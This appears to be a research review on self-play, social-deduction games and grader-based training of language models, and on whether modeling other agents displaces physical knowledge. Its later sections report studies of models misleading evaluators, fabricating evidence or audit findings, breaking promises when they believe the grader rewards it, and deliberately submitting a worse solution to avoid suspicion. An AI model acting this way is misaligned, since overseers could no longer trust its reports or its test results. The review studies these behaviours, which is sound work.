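General-purpose language models are trained on text about Newton's law, but they don't always use it where it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the remaining positions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well behind the best models.

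### Comparing the two sides

These results can't show whether language models understand other minds better than the physical world, because errors about an opponent's next move and errors about the force on a planet can't be measured on a common scale. Counting failures wouldn't help either, because researchers choose the tests and tend to publish surprising results.

The two kinds of failure look alike. Qwen2.5-7B learned to win at hide-and-seek without accurately tracking its opponent's beliefs, and the orbital network learned to predict positions without learning about forces. In both cases, training rewarded an output that the model could produce without knowing the underlying beliefs or forces. Researchers got better results in both cases by changing the training or the design, and saw no sign that the model had to give up knowledge of other minds to gain knowledge of the physical world,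 or the reverse.

Current models are also a weak test of what pressure from other agents would do. Much of the recent progress in reasoning came from training on mathematics and code, which involves no rival to outwit. If such a model does well on false-belief stories, the reason is probably that it learned from human text and reasons more carefully. If it misjudges what Adu can see, the cause is more likely a lack of visual experience than too much attention to other minds. Models that train in games against each other are a better test.

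The tests could still be useful for comparing a language model that trained against adaptive rivals with a control copy that did not. Both copies would predict the moves of unfamiliar hide-and-seek opponents and the forces on unfamiliar planets. Both tests have exact answers, so a researcher could compare the copies' errors on the planet test to check whether learning to model rivals had displaced modeling of the physical world.

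## What language models learn from playing games against each other

Several research groups have trained language models by having them play text games against copies of themselves, then tested them on mathematics. Mathematics problems involve no other agents, so these experiments test fairly directly whether social competition can build skills that aren't social.

### How a language model plays itself

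*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model play against itself in three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources that they value differently. A program describes the position in words and specifies which player the model is. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The program updates the game and gives the new position to the same model, which then plays the other side.

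At the end of a game, the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the winner's text, including its reasoning, more likely and the loser's text less likely.

The two roles are often unequal. In tic-tac-toe, for example, moving first is an advantage, so a win as the first player is weaker evidence of good play than a win as the second. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and trains on the difference between the result R and that average:

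b ← αb + (1−α)R, A = R − b

where α sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, while a loss counts as −1.4 and −0.6.

Without separate averages, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With separate averages, its written reasoning stayed at around 1,400 characters and its score rose from 40% to 47%.

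### Gains in mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested five models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions on science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of each model to imitate a larger model, using 25,000 records of it playing the same games.

| Model | Average score before (%) | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
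| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Every model improved at problems it had not practiced, so competing against another agent did not reduce formal skill here. But the first three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason step by step, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

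To find out what carried over, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for three kinds of reasoning in the games and in the mathematics solutions. Late in training, working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, calculating expected values in 78% and 28%, and recognizing patterns in 35% and 45%. The labels are broad enough that "pattern recognition" covers both noticing that an opponent bets aggressively and noticing that the sum of three consecutive integers is divisible by three. Similar percentages therefore don't show that the model learned the second skill from the first.

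### How much the opponent contributes

Liu and colleagues argue that the gains depend on an opponent that keeps improving. When they trained a model against a player that moved at random, its performance collapsed. Models trained against a fixed opponent, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, improved at first and then leveled off. The model that faced Gemini won none of its games early in training and 62.5% near the end. The model trained by self-play won about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training.

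This control rules out the idea that any reinforcement learning on these games would have worked equally well. It doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, though, because self-play also guarantees an evenly matched opponent. A model that loses every game receives the same reward whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. A fairer comparison would use a series of fixed opponents, each about as strong as the model at that stage of training. Liu and colleagues also mention an earlier system, ViGaL, which improved at mathematics after reinforcement learning on single-player visual games, so the improvement may not require an opponent.

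Another possibility is that self-play mainly taught the base models to follow instructions. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. Since the model did worse than random, it was probably making illegal moves or failing to state its moves properly. Across six different games, three of which it hadn't trained on, its average win rate rose from 18.7% before self-play to 59.5% after. But an instruction-tuned model with no game training averaged 57.6%, so ordinary instruction training could account for most of that improvement.

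*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better controls. The researchers had a language model invent new zero-sum games by filling in templates, with the code for rewards and hidden information fixed in advance. A model from a different family then wrote its own program for each game from the written rules, and the researchers rejected any game for which the two programs gave different winners. Together with SPIRAL's three games, the remaining games made up 29 families and 336 variants.

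Their model first imitated a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that had played these games against itself. Then it trained by self-play. The table shows the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects and positions. Whenever the model imitated reasoning, it trained on the same amount of imitation data.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
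| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model's moves without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitating its reasoning on problems that aren't games | 60.8 |
| Imitating its reasoning in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating its reasoning in GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Imitation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play for 2.4. Imitating solutions to ordinary problems helped nearly as much as imitating play. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Training subtracts an average from each result, and the gain from self-play also depends on how that average is set. There are so many game variants that the model plays most of them only a few times, so GameSmith combines the results of recent games with an estimate based on similar games. With SPIRAL's separate averages instead, self-play added only 0.2 points for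 Qwen3-4B-Base.

The moves-only control shows that learning the answer format alone is not enough. But it also taught the model to answer without thinking, which would itself lower the score, so we can't tell how much a better format helps a model that still reasons.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-4B, a model that could already follow instructions and reason, and trained it through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Its average score on seven tests rose from 60.7% to 62.8%. Most of the gain came from AQUA, a test of algebra word problems, where its score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. But even before self-play, the model scored 80.7% on AQUA when several copies debated the answer. A gap that large suggests that the 39.8% partly reflects how the model presented its answers.

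Yuan and colleagues' tic-tac-toe specialist gained 2.8 points when working alone and 2.6 in a debate. If these models had mainly learned to model other agents, we might expect a larger gain in the debate.

Self-play therefore seems to add at most about three points for a model that can already follow instructions and reason, and part of that may come from reinforcement learning in general. Base models gain more, but other training would probably have taught them much of the same. The results are still evidence that self-play doesn't displace formal skill, though they are weaker evidence that competition is an especially good way to build it.

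### Habits that stay in the game

A model can win at poker with a rule such as "kings usually win, so bet", which doesn't help with algebra. It can also win by listing the possible cases and comparing their expected values, which is useful in many other problems. Both methods earn the same reward for winning. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that ordinary self-play therefore teaches too many game-specific habits.

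They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's published code and got smaller gains than Liu and colleagues had. On the eight tests that both papers used, the average score rose by about 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Two of the tests were small sets of competition problems. The score on AIME 2024 stayed at 10%, and the score on AMC 2023 fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two problems.

Stratagem changes what the model learns from each game. GPT-4 reads the model's reasoning and gives it a score φ from 0 to 1 for how well it would apply outside the game, and a score ψ from −1 to 1 for whether it develops over the course of the game. Training then uses

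A′ = A · φ + 0.2ψ

in place of A. A win worth 0.6 counts as 0.8 if both scores are as high as possible. If both are as low as possible, it counts as −0.2, so training discourages the reasoning even though it won.

| Test | Before training (%) | SPIRAL, as Feng and colleagues ran it | Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
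| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

Five annotators also rated how abstract the reasoning was, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The untrained model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06. So ordinary self-play made the model's reasoning more general, though less than Stratagem did. Some of Stratagem's extra gain may reflect GPT-4's knowledge of what good reasoning looks like, which the games alone don't provide.

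Playing a wider range of games also helps. When Li and colleagues drew a fixed number of recorded games from more families, the average score rose from 59.1% with 4 families to 63.5% with 23. With all 29 families, adding more than about 1,000 recordings made little difference.

The skills that models carry over from games seem to depend on what the games contain. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on GameSmith's games instead of SPIRAL's three improved its scores most in mathematics, by 6.1 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to new betting and negotiation games that score hands and goods with arithmetic. Agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use ramps and boxes because winning depended on them, which suggests something similar.

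None of these studies tests physical modeling properly. The closest test is GameSmith's group of puzzles about following directions, recognizing shapes and tracking objects as people swap them. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate play in the new games raised its score on these puzzles from 59.5% to 78.4%, but training it to imitate solutions to other problems raised the score to 80.4%.

A few results hint that training on games can weaken other abilities. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 39.4% to 34.9% after training on all three games. The drop is nine questions, which could be chance, and SPIRAL's base models improved on the same test. One model in the GameSmith study, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 34.1% to 28.4% on knowledge questions after imitating play in SPIRAL's three games. Because the model was imitating play at that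 stage rather than competing, its drop looks more like ordinary forgetting than social modeling displacing other knowledge.

### Games with hidden roles

Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker have strategies that are safe against any opponent, so a model can play them well without studying its opponent. Social deduction games, in which some players hide which side they are on, depend much more on judging the other players.

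*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained on a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates move around a grid of rooms and do tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the players discuss it and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish every task.

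When crewmates were rewarded only for winning and completing tasks, they won more games but were bad at identifying the imposter. Even a model that had already learned to identify imposters soon lost the ability and voted more or less at random. A correct vote is a weak training signal because the crewmates can still lose, whereas a completed task always earns some reward. This result is roughly the reverse of the displacement in question, since performance in the game improved while social modeling got worse.

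Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by training listening and speaking directly. To train listening, they had each crewmate predict the imposter after every message. To train speaking, they rewarded each message by how much it increased the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assigned to the true imposter. If a message moves three crewmates from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.6. Together, these changes doubled the win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the listening training.

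The crewmates learned to accuse suspects by name and cite what they had seen, such as a player leaving the room where the body was. They also made up evidence when that was more convincing. The imposters, trained to lower B instead of raising it, learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and accuse someone else. After the two sides had trained against each other for several rounds, the crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games.

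In some early runs, the crewmates found an easier way to win by all staying silent and voting out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. This won nearly every game at first but would fail against any imposter that knew about it. The researchers prevented it by including one crewmate that didn't learn, so the others couldn't rely on a private convention.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in rewards for winning across six games. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify and vote out hidden wolves, the average reward briefly reached 0.88, then fell to 0.38. In Avalon, where players work out who is secretly on the evil side, it rose only from about 0.23 to 0.39.

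When the researchers rewarded correct guesses instead, a small Qwen model improved from 55% to 78% at telling the sides apart in Avalon. In Werewolf, its guesses improved most on later days, when it had seen more discussion and voting. Rewarding a model for changing other players' votes also worked, but the results varied widely. In four runs of the same experiment, the share of votes for the model's chosen target rose by 7 to 26 percentage points.

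One role in Avalon, the Assassin, did improve steadily when rewarded only for winning. The Assassin can win at the end of the game by correctly naming which opponent is Merlin. The trained Assassin said less and less during the game and concentrated on that guess. Rewarding only wins thus seems to build social modeling much more reliably when a single judgment about another player decides the game than when the result depends on many other things.

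Zhang and colleagues then trained all the players on one side together, with rewards for both reading and influencing others. In nine-player Werewolf, the villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Against nine models acting as the wolves, the villagers won 72% to 96% of games. This suggests that the training transfers to new opponents, but the trained model played every villager. Copies that trained together may easily trust and follow each other, as the two sides in DORA's own training did, and a team that combined the trained model with other models might do much worse.

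Competition can also teach agents to compromise. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play both people in conversations where their goals conflict, such as buying and selling a car. The model got better at persuasion and especially at seeking compromise, though the training reward scored neither directly. GPT-5 was the judge in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 rates highly.

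Neither social deduction study tested mathematics or physical knowledge, so they don't show whether training changed the models' abilities in those areas. But together with SPIRAL, they make it look less likely that models trained on games would automatically drift toward modeling each other more than the physical world. In SPIRAL, a reward for winning improved formal reasoning in small models. In the social deduction studies, the same kind of reward often failed to improve social reasoning, even though the games were about judging other players. The studies used different games and models, so this comparison is only suggestive. More capable models might also more easily connect a win to the judgments that produced it.

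### Opponents that adapt after training

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue that the usual way of developing AI leaves it unprepared for other agents. Developers train models on text, reward models and tests that stay fixed when the model changes, but after release, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to those changes. The probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, written P(s′ | s, a), then depends on the agent's policy.

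In one example, several AI systems compete to book restaurant tables. Each makes extra bookings to be sure of getting a table, so the restaurants' systems start to overbook. Restaurants that are officially full end up with empty tables. Each AI system does what its developer asked, but together they waste the tables they are competing for.

Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimization "self-undermining" because the more an agent exploits a pattern in others' behavior, the more reason those others have to change it. They expect the problem to get worse as agents become more capable and better at exploiting such patterns.

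The paper gives three reasons why it won't be enough for the agent to predict how others will adapt. Past data can't show how people will respond to a system that has never existed. People may change their behavior because they know the system is predicting it, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to work through. The paper adds that even perfect prediction would not make a decision legitimate if the people it affects have no way to challenge it.

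Partial prediction can still be very useful, despite these good reasons to doubt complete prediction. LOLA agents anticipated only their opponent's next learning step, and this improved their results. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates performed well even against imposters trained specifically to beat them.

If Trivedi and colleagues are right, models trained mainly on fixed problems should be weakest at dealing with agents that respond to them. Developers who want their models to handle such agents would then have a reason to train social modeling specifically, which could make it grow faster for a while. But the grain trader's knowledge of particular rivals should go out of date much sooner than its knowledge of rainfall. An agent could therefore devote more and more of its effort to other agents without getting correspondingly better at predicting them.

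The paper is mainly an argument, supported by examples such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high. Trivedi and colleagues want to test it with evaluations in which the other agents keep adapting to the system under test. The opponent in SPIRAL adapts during training, but it is always a copy of the model and learns in the same way. The wolves that Zhang and colleagues used to test their villagers did not learn. Training the wolves against the villagers for a few hundred games would show how much of that 72% to 96% win rate depends on fixed opponents.

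## What models learn when people or other models judge them

In tic-tac-toe, the rules determine who won, and nothing a player says can change the result. Many of the tasks people want AI to do have no such rules. If a developer trains a model to write reports on next season's harvest, a grader, which can be a person, a model or a program, has to decide which reports are good, and that decision becomes the reward.

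When a grader scores reports by forming an opinion of them, a model can raise its score by writing better reports or by getting better at predicting and influencing what the grader believes. The second way draws on social modeling, even when the task itself is mostly physical, such as forecasting a harvest.

### When persuasion becomes the cheaper route

How much each route pays depends on how much of the work the grader can check. Suppose the grader checks a randomly chosen share c of the reports and approves those only if they are correct. It approves the others if it finds them convincing. If a share q of the reports are correct and a share p are convincing, the share it approves is

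cq + (1−c)p

Suppose also that the same amount of training can raise either q by 1 percentage point or p by 4 (these numbers are invented), because sounding sure about a harvest is easier to learn than forecasting one.

| Share of reports the grader can check | Extra approval from more correct reports (points) | Extra approval from more convincing reports (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
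| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 3.60 |

Below 80%, persuasion takes less effort. A grader can easily check a forecast of tomorrow's rain by waiting a day, but a forecast for next season is nearly impossible to check if the grader has to score it now.

In this example, being correct still helps a model unless the grader can't check anything, while becoming more persuasive stops helping once every report is convincing. A model with enough training would therefore learn to be both correct and persuasive. But if several models compete for the same audience, becoming more persuasive may never stop helping, because each model has to be more convincing than the others.

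### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sell electronics, campaign for candidates and post about the news. Each model wrote two messages about every product, candidate or news article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose one of the two messages and explained why.

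In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each of the 20 people thought, which trains social modeling directly. Text feedback worked slightly better on average, but when both methods were compared against the original models, its advantage was less than one percentage point in each task.

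The table shows how models trained with text feedback performed against their original versions on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original (%) | Messages with false or misleading claims before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
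| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description named no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, though the article gave at least 78. A toll of 80 is hardly more gripping than 78, so that error may be carelessness rather than an attempt to persuade.

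The paper reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. For example, Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which the paper reports as a 188.6% rise. The 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches by Llama amounts to about three pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o's count for the original Llama varied by more than that when it checked the same pitches again. The election results are better evidence, because false claims rose by more than a quarter in both models.

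The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or articles behind them. In the earlier example's terms, c was close to zero, so the audience could penalize a false claim only if it sounded implausible. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. They also note that a simulated audience may prefer messages written in its own style.

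When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the trained models still won more often, and deceptive sales pitches still increased, by 18% on average. But false claims in election messages no longer increased on average.

One result did carry over to people. Human participants chose between sales pitches from the trained Llama and the original, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate in simulation. However, they only said which product they would rather buy and didn't spend any money. If shoppers start to leave purchases to AI assistants, as El and Zou think they might, simulated audiences will become fairly realistic.

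### What makes AI persuasive to people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on real people at a much larger scale. Across three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models tried to persuade participants on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

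The researchers then compared what made models more persuasive with what happened to the accuracy of their claims.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.59 | more accurate, if later training is the same |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.32 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
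| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | +3.50 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | 62% of claims accurate instead of 78% (newer GPT-4o) |
| Imitating conversations that had persuaded people | +0.26 (could be chance) | 4.9 points more accurate claims |

The second row involves social modeling most directly. A copy of GPT-4o was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, and it then chose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With this predictor choosing its replies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from about 6 points of persuasion to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

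Knowing about the person helped much less. Giving a model a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or training it on such details along with age and political views, added 0.43 points on average. Some strategies that target a listener's feelings or values, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Models persuaded people most effectively by supplying many facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. To persuade people this way, a model needs to know a lot about the world, or at least to produce statements that sound as if it does.

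Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues read this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct. A model that quickly produces many claims gets more of them wrong, and rewarding it for changing minds does little to correct the errors. The most persuasive combination they could identify moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, and 16.0% of its claims were inaccurate.

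These were paid participants discussing political opinions, and people elsewhere may not want to argue with a chatbot for nine minutes. Still, AI keeps getting more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

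### Debate before a judge

A developer can also try to set up the judging so that persuasion favors accurate answers. In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which made the better case. Each debater still has to predict what the judge will believe, but a false claim is risky because the opponent gains by exposing it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested this idea with debates in rounds, swapping which debater defended which answer. The judges reached more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive, so in this case the incentive to persuade a judge led to better knowledge of the facts, at least for the judge.

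More persuasive debaters don't necessarily have this effect. Suppose a judge picks each side with probability proportional to the strength of its case, and the true answer has a strength of 6 and the false one 4. The judge is right 60% of the time. If training doubles both strengths, to 12 and 8, accuracy stays at 60%. If it raises them to 12 and 6, because the true side has more evidence to find, accuracy rises to 67%. If it raises both to 9, accuracy falls to 50%. Training debaters to be more persuasive therefore makes the judge more accurate only if it strengthens the true case by a larger proportion than the false one.

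Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded unsure listeners equally well whether they argued for falsehoods or truths. Arguments for falsehoods were less persuasive than arguments for truths only when the listener was already confident of the truth. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong, so confidence in the truth could protect only about 12% of all answers.

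Arguing for the truth also helped language models less than it helped human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general. The paper suggests that this advantage might shrink as AI gets more persuasive. But each listener heard only one side, and an opponent who pointed out errors could restore some of the advantage. The result therefore challenges an assumption behind debate, but the experiment didn't test debate itself.

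Having a judge compare two pieces of work may make training more robust, even if neither side argues against the other. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden misbehavior. When the reward scored each investigation separately, Haiku learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Training was more robust when a judge instead compared two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models without hidden misbehavior to keep Haiku from raising too many false alarms.

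The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it also did well on harder targets outside its training. So training on a judge's opinion can build a real skill. But El and Zou's audience also compared pairs of messages, and false claims still increased. One likely reason for the difference is that Rosu and Wang had planted the misbehavior themselves, so an investigation had a known answer to find.

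### Being right and seeming right

For years, developers have trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and the model learns to produce ones they would approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this can make evaluators worse at spotting mistakes. Because the training reward was imperfect, the models learned to persuade evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong.

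The researchers also tried a perfect reward, which a model received only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The models' work became more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the models had not been rewarded for explaining themselves well, so people often found the explanations unconvincing and marked the answers "unsure".

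Being right and seeming right are therefore partly separate skills, and training improves whichever one earns the reward. This comparison is fairly close to the test with two copies of the grain trader, because it changes the reward and then measures both skills. It shows that human approval can be a poor guide to whether a model is getting better at its task, but not that learning to persuade destroys knowledge the model already has.

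### Models that reason about their grader

In recent years, developers have relied more on programs to score their models' work, especially in coding. A model can still learn to think about what such a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one after a stray block of data suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers.

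The grader usually rewards what the developer intends, so a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves like one that tries to satisfy the developer. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about each party's preferences. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style, such as single quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents don't describe how AI models behave, so the model can't simply copy behavior from them.

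If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the style that its grader prefers, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style although its grader prefers the other, the measure is

Δ = ln(R₁/(1−R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1−R₂))

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers use log-odds because a percentage already near 0 or 100 can't go much lower or higher.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership,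 changed much less.

The effect was largest in tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
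| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late version acted much more honestly than the early one when it thought honesty would be rewarded, and much less honestly when it thought the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded training had made it more honest. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

The researchers tested their method on models whose aims they already knew. Models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership showed the expected preference in all four tests. A model trained to please users favored them over the grader in only one test. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that model, an explanation that is plausible but leaves some doubt. In another check, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat at its tasks followed the grader's preferred style by an average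 margin of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo had too little reinforcement learning, or was not capable enough to form a clear idea of its grader. One production run at OpenAI and one failed replication are not enough to say how common reward-seeking is.

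### Is the grader another agent?

A reward-seeking model predicts what something else will approve, which resembles social modeling. But Schoen, who co-wrote the study, points out in online comments that the grader that models think about isn't a person and doesn't seem to be any other human authority. In coding tasks, models often search for a literal grading program. Predicting whether a fixed program will print "pass" is closer to working out how a vending machine responds to coins than to predicting a person's judgment.

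In other cases, the model clearly predicts a mind. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that had obtained the correct answers to a test without permission. It submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Some models also treated the researchers' questions about graders as a trap and chose the answer they predicted an evaluator would prefer. Both behaviors require a model to predict what an evaluator will infer from its actions, which takes at least one more level of reasoning than predicting the score.

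There is also some evidence that representing the grader helps a model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

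### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Training makes whatever goes with high reward more common, including traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. If a trait has no other reason to change, its average changes by

Cov(w, z) / w̄

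where z is the trait, w is the success of each individual and w̄ is the average success. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in half of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, and the others earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so if training copies attempts in proportion to their reward, the share that reason about the grader rises by 0.10, from 50% to 60%.

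The researchers tested this on features inside a model while it trained on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker. A model could therefore become better at modeling its grader as a side effect, much as brains grew in González-Forero's simulation.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for these pressures. It predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis with a toy model, reached a similar conclusion.

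A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a single coding task. In 10% of them, it uses a trick that works only on that task, and in 1% it reasons about the grader. Both methods earn the same reward, so training reinforces the trick 1,000 times and reasoning about the grader 100 times. If the developer instead spreads the same 10,000 attempts over 100 tasks, each with its own trick, training reinforces each trick only 10 times. But it still reinforces reasoning about the grader 100 times, because that works on every task.

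In the toy model, a greater variety of tasks can also make up for a habit being rarer at the start. If the model in the example reasoned about the grader in only 0.1% of its attempts, training would reinforce that habit 10 times, no more often than each trick. With 1,000 tasks, the habit would again have a tenfold advantage over each trick.

But the argument applies to every strategy that works widely. Arithmetic and careful checking have nothing to do with a grader, yet they are also useful in many environments. Varied training should strengthen them too, so it doesn't by itself favor social modeling over other general skills. Knowledge that helps with only a few tasks is more likely to lag. A fact about rainfall in one region is useful in a small part of such training, while a good guess about what graders reward is useful nearly everywhere. Models could therefore learn to model the grader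 faster than they gain some kinds of physical knowledge, although neither analysis tests this.

### Graders that cannot be persuaded

Some graders can't be persuaded, so a model gets no extra reward from them for predicting people better. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a confident tone or a flattering comment can't help. A laboratory instrument measures whether a molecule binds to its target, regardless of the model's explanation.

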